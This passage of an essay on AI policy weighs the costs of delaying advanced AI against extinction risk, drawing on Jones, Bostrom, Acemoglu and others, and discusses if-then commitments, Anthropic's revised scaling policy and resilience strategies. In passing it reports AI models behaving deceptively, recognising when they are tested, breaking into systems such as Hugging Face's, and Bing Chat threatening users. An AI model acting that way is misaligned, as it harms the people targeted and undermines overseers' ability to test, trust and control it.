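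A frontier law could still hold back small companies indirectly. Thousands of businesses build products on a few frontier models, and if a licensing office takes six months to approve a model, they all have to wait. Broughel illustrates the harm of delay with golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He says that, by some estimates, regulation kept it off the market for as much as ten years, and that countless lives were lost in poor countries as a result.

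### How much is it worth paying to avoid a 1% risk?

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies that figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). Removing a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person,

which is more than a year's US output per head, about $85,000. If the danger falls somewhere in the next 10 to 20 years, Americans could reasonably give up 5% to 10% of their income every year to remove it. Anna, who expected a licensing law to cut the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, should accept a cost of up to $50,000 per American, if by catastrophe she means that everyone dies.

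Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans, faced with a death rate of about 0.3%, gave up nearly 4% of a year's output. He recognises that the comparison has limits and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 assumes that money can buy the risk away entirely. To allow for spending that works less well, Jones derives a formula for s, the share of income worth spending:

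s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of average consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years. With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so it would be worth spending a little under 2% of income.

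Jones's full model gives much higher figures. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with varying assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs. It is also zero if the starting risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same.

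The paper's weak point is its estimate of effectiveness, because nobody knows what another billion dollars of safety work would achieve. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper's boldness in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* but noted the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs. The result that spending should be zero at a 0.1% risk also depends on a guess that even the first dollar buys little safety, so it is not an argument against a cheap measure that works.

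Jones assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and estimates how much to spend on making it safer, so his result also doesn't show that governments should restrict AI. A response sceptic could accept every number and propose spending the money on alignment research. Jones himself asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for it. But his work does undermine the claim that a 1% risk is too small to justify a large sacrifice.

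### How much risk is economic growth worth?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones considered how long people should keep using AI if it raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for every year they use it.

The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. Under one standard assumption, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. In that case, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year, they should never start using the AI, even under the first assumption.

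A second model calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting in return for AI. The rows in the table differ in how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises.

| Value of extra income | 10% growth | Unlimited income | 10% growth, and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Falls faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Falls fastest | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

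In the lower two rows, even unlimited income is worth only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable can gain only so much from more money. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra income does, and halving the death rate in Jones's model would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The economic case for accepting a large risk from AI therefore depends mainly on medicine.

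A cutoff of 29% is the highest risk that people should accept if their only other choice is to do without AI for good. It doesn't justify taking a 29% risk that a few years of safety work could reduce to 5%, and Jones says that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's work and shows that the case for a large gamble weakens if the economy can also grow without advanced AI. Most of the interventions that governments are considering would delay or change AI, so it is more useful to ask what people would lose from a delay.

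### The price of a year's delay

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. Suppose AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then cost 60 million lives, and extinction would cost 8 billion. The delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the delay breaks even at 0.075 points.

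The longer an intervention delays superintelligence, the more it has to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day waiting period for each new model would postpone superintelligence by 126 days. If superintelligence would end all deaths, that delay has to cut the risk by about 0.26 percentage points, and a ten-year pause has to cut it by 7.5. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points, which is far more than needed to justify the delay.

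A delay is harder to justify for people who think the risk is low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% can't support a one-year delay if AI would end all deaths, because even removing the risk completely would save fewer lives than would be lost during the delay. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would have to remove 15% of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the delay would have to remove only 7.5% of the risk if AI would end all deaths, or 0.75% if it would prevent a tenth of them.

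A tenth may be too high for the first few years. New medicines need trials, factories and clinics, and today's models could still help with drug research during a pause in training new ones. But counting only deaths leaves out everything else AI might improve. If AI made everyone's life 10% better, each person would lose the equivalent of a tenth of a year from a year's delay. For someone with 40 years left, offsetting that loss would take a further cut of 0.23 percentage points in extinction risk, beyond the cut needed to offset any deaths.

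Counting years of life instead of lives usually favours delay, because most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose ordinary medical progress would give each of them another 20 years, while the average living person has 40 years left. The break-even point then halves, to about 0.38 points.

If AI could stop ageing altogether, the people saved by hurrying might gain a thousand years each, but everyone else would stand to lose as much if AI killed them first. The extra years multiply both sides of the comparison, so the break-even point goes back to 0.75.

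| What counts | AI would prevent all deaths | AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people alive today | 0.75 points | 0.075 points |
| Years of life, with ordinary medical progress | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| Lives today, plus 8 billion future people | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| Lives today, plus a trillion future people | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

The figures are the cut in extinction risk at which a one-year delay breaks even.

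None of this is an argument against a rule that causes no delay. A company can publish a safety plan or report an incident without making anyone wait longer for a cure.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) that accepting a high risk from AI could be rational. He considers only the interests of people alive now, who are dying at a rate of 170,000 a day and will all die without some medical breakthrough. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette.

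His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

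(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the danger. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research saves more people from an AI catastrophe than die of other causes during that year. The table gives the best delay in his basic model.

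| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Each year, the risk falls by a percentage of what remains, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. Waiting is pointless if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. The longest waits are justified when research progresses at a moderate pace or the initial risk is extremely high.

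The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its head start, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could push the work into military laboratories or become permanent. He does not claim that his models settle what governments should do.

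One assumption in Bostrom's basic model makes the delay it recommends too short. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, he gives everyone a constant one in 40 chance of dying each year. That would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times both the real number and the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the real death rate of 0.75% in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about eleven years. In practice the best delay would be somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but it would still be much longer than eight months.

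Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but a company that builds superintelligence chooses for everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

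The surgery comparison is also weak because a failed operation kills only the patient, while extinction would kill the patient's children too. Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. Bostrom replied that people also love their ageing parents, which is a reason to hurry, and that he was examining one moral view without endorsing it as the whole truth. But people can want their parents to live longer and still refuse to risk their whole family's lives for it.

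### Do people who don't yet exist count?

A "person-affecting" view considers only existing people, while longtermists hold that the interests of future generations matter enormously because there could be so many of them. The choice between these views can change the answer more than any other assumption. If the calculation includes a trillion future people, a one-year delay breaks even at 0.006 points instead of 0.75.

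Each view has consequences that most people would reject. A commenter who criticized Bostrom imagined a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. On a strictly person-affecting view, little is wrong with this, but the commenter was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. The commenter also argued that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's model, they would have staked humanity's survival on any faint hope of immortality.

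Longtermism would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. If a trillion future lives each count as much as one of the 8 billion present lives, the present generation should accept almost any hardship to make extinction slightly less likely. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley conclude that democratic governments can't base policy on such a demanding argument. They also think governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving special weight to the distant future.

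Bostrom and his critics disagreed about what voters want. One critic pointed to nuclear waste, which governments plan to contain for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens and leave large debts to the next generation. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. Both sides may be right, since people can care about the future of humanity and still care much more about their own families.

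Counting just one future generation nearly doubles the best level of safety spending in Jones's model, from 15.8% of output to 29.5%. This assumes that the generation is the size of today's population and that each newborn has twice as much life to lose as the average adult.

Concern for the future can also favour taking the risk. In one version of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones gives future people almost as much weight as present ones and assumes that AI halves the death rate. The acceptable risk of extinction then rises above 90%, because the many people born in the future would also live longer. This result again assumes that rejecting AI is permanent. If people can get the same medicine more safely a few years later, future generations would keep almost all of the benefit, so it would no longer be a reason to hurry.

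### Pascal's mugging

Critics of AI regulation sometimes say that its supporters have fallen for "Pascal's mugging", a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Bostrom's later version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal that if he hands over his wallet, the mugger will return tomorrow with a fortune. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however unlikely he thinks the payment is, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make the deal look worthwhile.

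Broughel thinks arguments about extinction can work the same way. If the loss is large enough, any cost seems justified to reduce even the remotest chance of it, and a government could go bankrupt "chasing phantom risks". He wants regulators to ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the remedy works, rather than multiply the size of the loss by its probability. He accepts that strict limits can make sense when a disaster is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible.

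The charge of Pascal's mugging is weak against someone who puts the risk at 1% or more. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that, and no one considers this a Pascal's mugging. The charge is also weak at 0.1% if the proposed measure is cheap and would remove a fair share of the risk.

The objection that a tiny chance of catastrophe could justify unlimited spending also has little force against a calculation that counts only people alive today, because the possible loss is then limited. At $10 million a life and about 340 million Americans, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $10 per person, or $3.4 billion in total. A cut of one in a billion is worth one cent per person, or $3.4 million in total, which happens to match the high cost estimate for the Commerce Department's reporting rule. A cut of one in a trillion is worth $3,400 in total.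 The amount a government should spend shrinks with the probability.

Counting vast numbers of future people removes the ceiling on the value of reducing the risk. In a 2013 paper that Häggström quotes, Bostrom claimed that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If only people alive today are counted, the same cut would save an expected 80 lives. A government that accepted the larger figure could justify almost any expense, and Broughel's charge would be fair.

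The value of a measure depends on how much it reduces the risk, and that reduction can be tiny even when the risk is large. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may still propose spending billions of dollars to lower it by one in a hundred million. Nobody can tell whether a measure with such a small effect helps at all, because estimates of the risk itself can change enormously with the format of a survey question. A law with such a small expected benefit could just as easily increase the risk by pushing a little work towards a less careful company.

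## Should governments wait for more evidence?

When estimates of the risk, the benefits and the costs are so uncertain, many people would rather governments waited for more evidence. Waiting makes sense if the evidence will arrive in time to act on it, and if a hasty law would do damage that later governments would struggle to undo.

### The case for waiting

The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reproduces the conclusion of an essay in which Cochrane tells readers to "just relax" about AI. He was replying to the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that disrupting complex social relations can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. Cochrane agreed, but argued that regulators can't prevent consequences that nobody can foresee. He would instead rely on competition, the rule of law, and institutions such as the media and universities "to detect and remedy problems as they occur".

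Early rules can easily target the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock (2026) recall in *Radical Optionality* that Congress passed a law on home taping in 1992, just before personal computers made most of it obsolete. They think California's SB 1047 would have become outdated almost as quickly. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run behind a leading model. That was far below the bill's $100 million threshold, which legislators could have changed only by passing a new bill.

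Bad rules can also be hard to remove. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that American agencies must follow so many procedures to change a rule that they often don't try. While the rule remains, it may protect the largest companies. When Mississippi made social media platforms verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Dickinson would leave most new problems to the general law of contract, negligence and fraud, which judges can apply case by case.

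Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot had invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline negligent. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, which gives this approach some theoretical support.

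Courts can deal with incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim survived and could sue, but they are much less useful against a catastrophe. Nobody could sue after human extinction. Even if people survived to sue, a company worth $1 trillion could lose at most $1 trillion in court, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it no more reason to prevent $100 trillion of damage than to prevent $1 trillion.

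Chisholm would allow a rule that applies before anyone gets hurt, provided lawmakers say exactly what the danger is, explain why existing law can't deal with it, and make the rule no broader than necessary. They could meet the first two conditions fairly easily for catastrophic misalignment, so a narrow law on frontier models could pass his test.

### Control gets harder as a technology spreads

David Collingridge described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. A law against dust would not have reduced traffic or exhaust fumes. By the time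 people understood those problems, they had built cities around cars.

Collingridge's dilemma is especially serious for AI because some steps cannot be reversed. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies. Winter and Bullock estimate that governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers, so a government that starts when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

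Economists use "option value" to mean the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more. A government that postpones a dam can still build it next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. Avoiding the permanent choice can therefore be worthwhile, even if that choice looks slightly better today.

In AI policy, this reasoning applies to both sides. Extinction is permanent, which is a reason to restrict dangerous models early. But a licensing agency may be nearly permanent too, once it has staff, a budget and companies that benefit from its rules, and the death of a patient waiting for a delayed drug is also irreversible. The economist Robert Pindyck described the same conflict in environmental policy, where irreversible damage is a reason to act early and spending that can't be recovered is a reason to wait.

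Option value therefore gives the most support to measures that are easy to undo. Winter and Bullock base their strategy on this idea. They would avoid heavy regulation for now, but spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparing to regulate well. These preparations include reporting rules, outside audits, government testing and protection for whistleblowers.

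They say such measures would cost companies almost nothing, and that the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would only have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The department forecast a higher burden, but still a very low one for a frontier developer. The strategy's greater weakness is that preparation alone doesn't hold back a dangerous model, because the government also has to use its new powers in time.

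### How likely is a warning in time?

A simple example shows how much depends on the warning. Suppose that acting now costs $10 billion, and that there is a 10% chance of a danger that would cost $200 billion. Action would prevent 80% of that loss. If the government never acts, the expected loss is $20 billion. If it acts now, the expected loss falls to $4 billion, and the total expected cost, including the measure itself, is $14 billion.

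Now suppose the government waits and acts only if it gets a warning. If there is no danger, it spends nothing. If there is a danger and the warning comes in time, it pays 10 for the measure and still suffers a loss of 40. If the warning doesn't come in time, it loses 200. Let w be the chance that a real danger gives a warning in time. The expected cost of waiting is

10% × [w × 50 + (1 − w) × 200] = 20 − 15w.

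The cost of waiting is below 14 only if w is above 40%. If w is 80%, the cost is 8, so keeping the choice open is worth 6.

The table shows how high w has to be for waiting to be cheaper if the measure still removes 80% of the loss.

| Chance of danger | Measure costs 2 | Measure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Above 76% | Any value |
| 10% | Above 89% | Above 40% |
| 30% | Above 97% | Above 84% |

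It is therefore consistent to want a cheap reporting rule immediately and to wait for a warning before supporting an expensive one.

The threshold also depends on what happens while the government waits. If AI spreads so far that late action removes only 40% of the loss, w has to exceed 86% in the original example. If the government learns enough to design a measure that removes 95% of the loss, the threshold falls to 33%.

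An expiry date can make acting now more attractive. Suppose the measure would cost only 3 if there turned out to be no danger, because the government would learn this early and let the law lapse. The expected cost of acting now would fall from 14 to 7.7, and waiting would be better only if w exceeded 82%. Opponents who worry that bad laws last forever should therefore be more willing to accept a law with an expiry date, if they believe legislators will honour it.

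For AI, nobody knows w. The incidents of 2026 show that some warnings come before a catastrophe, but someone has to notice them and the government then has to act. Anthropic overlooked one break-in by its own model for seven months. If a catastrophe came a year after the first clear warning, a law with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month lead time would be too late even if Congress passed it on the day of the warning. The example also leaves out false alarms, which would weaken the case for waiting for a warning.

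### A model of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), models the timing problem more formally. In its model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe.

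The best policy in this model is gradual adoption. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage adopt the technology first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. In the main example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

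A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because it will also do more damage if it goes wrong. Its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay makes little difference to them, while a disaster could wipe them out. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, a technology that improves faster should instead spread faster.

Companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by industry, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries until the technology has a longer safety record.

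Their assumptions also show how little reassurance a few quiet years should provide. After t years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous is

0.2e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8).

After 20 quiet years, the probability of danger falls from 20% to about 8%. After the nearly four years since the 2023 call for a pause, it would have fallen only to about 17%, which partly answers McAfee's doubts about the pause. Quiet years would be even weaker evidence of safety if the danger grows as models become more capable.

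Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports caution more than it supports any particular timetable. It assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If they learn mostly by using it, as Belrose argues about alignment research, early experiments are more valuable than the model implies, as Acemoglu and Lensman recognise. They also measure harm in lost output, which suits cyberattacks better than extinction. And they study the adoption of technology by industries, whereas OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before any industry had adopted them.

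### The precautionary principle

The strongest version of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might endanger the public until its proponents prove it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this would rule out every option, because all of them carry risks. Banning a drug, for example, may kill patients it would have cured. A government that followed the principle literally could neither permit advanced AI nor ban it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people concentrate on some risks, often the most vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

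Dickinson cites Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* in his argument for legal restraint, but Sunstein accepts a narrower form of precaution, the "anti-catastrophe principle," for dangers whose worst case is catastrophic and whose probability nobody can estimate reliably. Under this principle, governments may take special measures against the worst case, but they should consider the cost, prefer the cheapest measures that work, and check that the measures don't create catastrophic risks of their own.

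Misalignment fits this description well. Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can give a well-founded estimate of the risk, but Sunstein treats the lack of such an estimate as one of the conditions for taking special care. The principle doesn't settle which measure to choose, however. Someone can accept it and still oppose a national pause because they expect a more dangerous developer to take the lead. Winter and Bullock add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so delaying it could also lead to catastrophe.

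### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

In September 2024, days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They wanted more transparency, research on how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines, and a blueprint that would match possible developments in AI to suitable policies.

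Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding strong evidence before acting can stop that evidence from appearing. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had launched successfully nine times before the launch that killed its crew.

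Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the United States had fully met one, by setting up a government AI institute, and the European Union had met nine. California has since required safety plans and incident reports, and protected whistleblowers, through SB 53.

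They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI companies that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the companies. These ties are a reason to examine the argument more carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

Both groups want more transparency and neither opposes all regulation, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They differ more on how much research should come first. Bommasani and colleagues want more rigorous research before governments decide which models a rule should cover. Casper and colleagues would start with a rough threshold based on cost or computing power, since a mistake would only make some companies fill in unnecessary forms. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on registration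 and incident reports. Their argument doesn't justify a pause or a licensing law, because a badly chosen threshold could then keep useful products off the market.

### If-then commitments

Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint resembles an if-then commitment, a rule that sets in advance which restriction will follow from which finding. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, a model becomes able to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only if determined users can't get that help from it, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions has to stop until it can.

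Karnofsky sees if-then commitments as a compromise between people who disagree about timing. Someone who expects the capability next year can also expect strong safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive can accept the rule because it should require little beyond testing. In the worked example, an if-then commitment raises w because nobody has to negotiate a response after the warning comes.

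The compromise depends on tests that can detect the capability. The ideal test, asking novices to build a real weapon with the model's help, is out of the question. Developers therefore use easier substitutes, such as biology exam questions, and may set the trigger below the dangerous level to leave a margin for error. Misalignment is even harder to test for, because models may recognise that they are being tested.

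People may also ignore a trigger when it arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes commitments that someone might have written in 2020, with deceptive behaviour by an AI model as an obvious reason to pause. Models have since behaved deceptively, and companies have not paused.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic has run the most prominent trial of if-then commitments. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and dropped the implied promise to pause even if competitors did not. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the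 pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But it turned stronger security, designed to stop even governments from stealing a model, into a recommendation for the industry.

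The old promise was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote in the policy's second version that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still regret the change, because a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious.

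Anthropic also raised one of its capability thresholds. Under the old policy, the company had to argue in detail that the risks were acceptable if a model could do all the work of one of its junior researchers. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR estimated in October that AI had made Anthropic's research and development about 1.9 times as fast, which suggests that even the higher threshold may be close, although faster research doesn't necessarily mean equally fast progress.

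Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to change them, though he accepts that people could easily have got a different impression. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

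The episode is good evidence that a voluntary if-then commitment is weakest when keeping it would hurt the company most. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November without any such commitment, but only by six weeks, and a pause long enough to lose its lead would be a much harder test. A law could remove the pressure from American rivals by binding them all, and Anthropic says in its policy that outside oversight of every frontier developer is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. Legislators could still weaken a trigger as it came close to being met, especially if Chinese companies were catching up, but they would have to do so in a public vote.

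## Can stronger defences in society replace limits on AI developers?

If-then commitments and licensing laws both apply to the companies that build AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would instead put most of the effort into protecting possible targets of an attack, such as hospitals, power grids and widely used software. This resilience strategy is the most developed alternative that response sceptics have offered.

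### What makes an intervention extraordinary?

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he was much more worried than they were about its dangers. He argued that AI models acquire abilities their developers don't foresee, so governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which sets out their three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it is precautionary, it restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government.

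Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification for it, especially when a less restrictive measure would address the same risk. They also worry that banning a model because a criminal used it to write malicious software would burden everyone who used it for something else.

An intervention with any one of these marks is somewhat extraordinary, and each additional mark means it needs stronger justification. The MONITOR Act, for instance, would require approval before any harm had happened and would restrict developers because of what their customers might do. It would go through Congress in the ordinary way, so it has two of the three marks. As a measure against misalignment it has only one, because the harm would come from the developer's own system.

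Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments overreach when a technology is new. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that societies have sometimes accepted a lasting increase in government power, as when terrorists' use of dynamite spurred the growth of FBI surveillance.

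### One chokepoint or many layers

Nonproliferation protects society only by restricting access to the most capable models. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that one breakthrough in cheaper training could defeat that restriction, and that the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. Resilience spreads protection across many organisations, so one failure doesn't remove all of it.

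Suppose that limits on access would stop 99% of attempted attacks, and that three independent defences would each stop 80%. The limits would let through 1% of attacks and the three defences together 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, so the two approaches would perform about equally well at first. If someone then published an equally capable open-weight model, the limits would stop nothing, but if one of the three defences failed, the other two would still stop 96% of attacks. Together, the limits and all three defences would let through only 0.008% while they all worked.

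Real defences are less independent than this, because many organisations run the same software and one flaw can defeat them all. The chokepoint may also hold longer than the few months Kapoor and Narayanan expect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months on its cyber tests in 2025 and by less in later tests. AISI cautions that these results don't show whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps closed models have made since.

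Kapoor and Narayanan model their approach to cybersecurity on the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds knocked leading shopping sites and search engines offline. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing code automatically and fixing it faster, while computers stayed on general sale. Some of their best tools were fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Criminals can download them too, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they have better access to their own systems.

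Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI-assisted attack drills for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have weak defences. They also want rewards for people who find flaws in these organisations' systems, not only in technology companies' products.

Their biological measures target the steps between knowing how to make a weapon and having one. An attacker with good instructions from an AI model still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, track access to dangerous materials and use AI to judge how risky new compounds are. They can also ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to see where the controls fail. These measures would also help against attackers who had never used AI, so the money would not be wasted if AI turned out to be less dangerous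 than people fear.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, place the strategy within a wider view of AI. They chart how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. In their view, many AI company heads see the power and overlook the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities. Other people see the obstacles but want to shield existing institutions from change. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both seriously, and the three have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work in it.

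They treat alignment as one defence among several and say that resilience "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes defences necessary whatever limits governments place on developers. The chart describes the critics less convincingly. Someone can believe that clinical trials will slow AI's effect on medicine and still fear that a model will escape from a laboratory, where there are far fewer obstacles.

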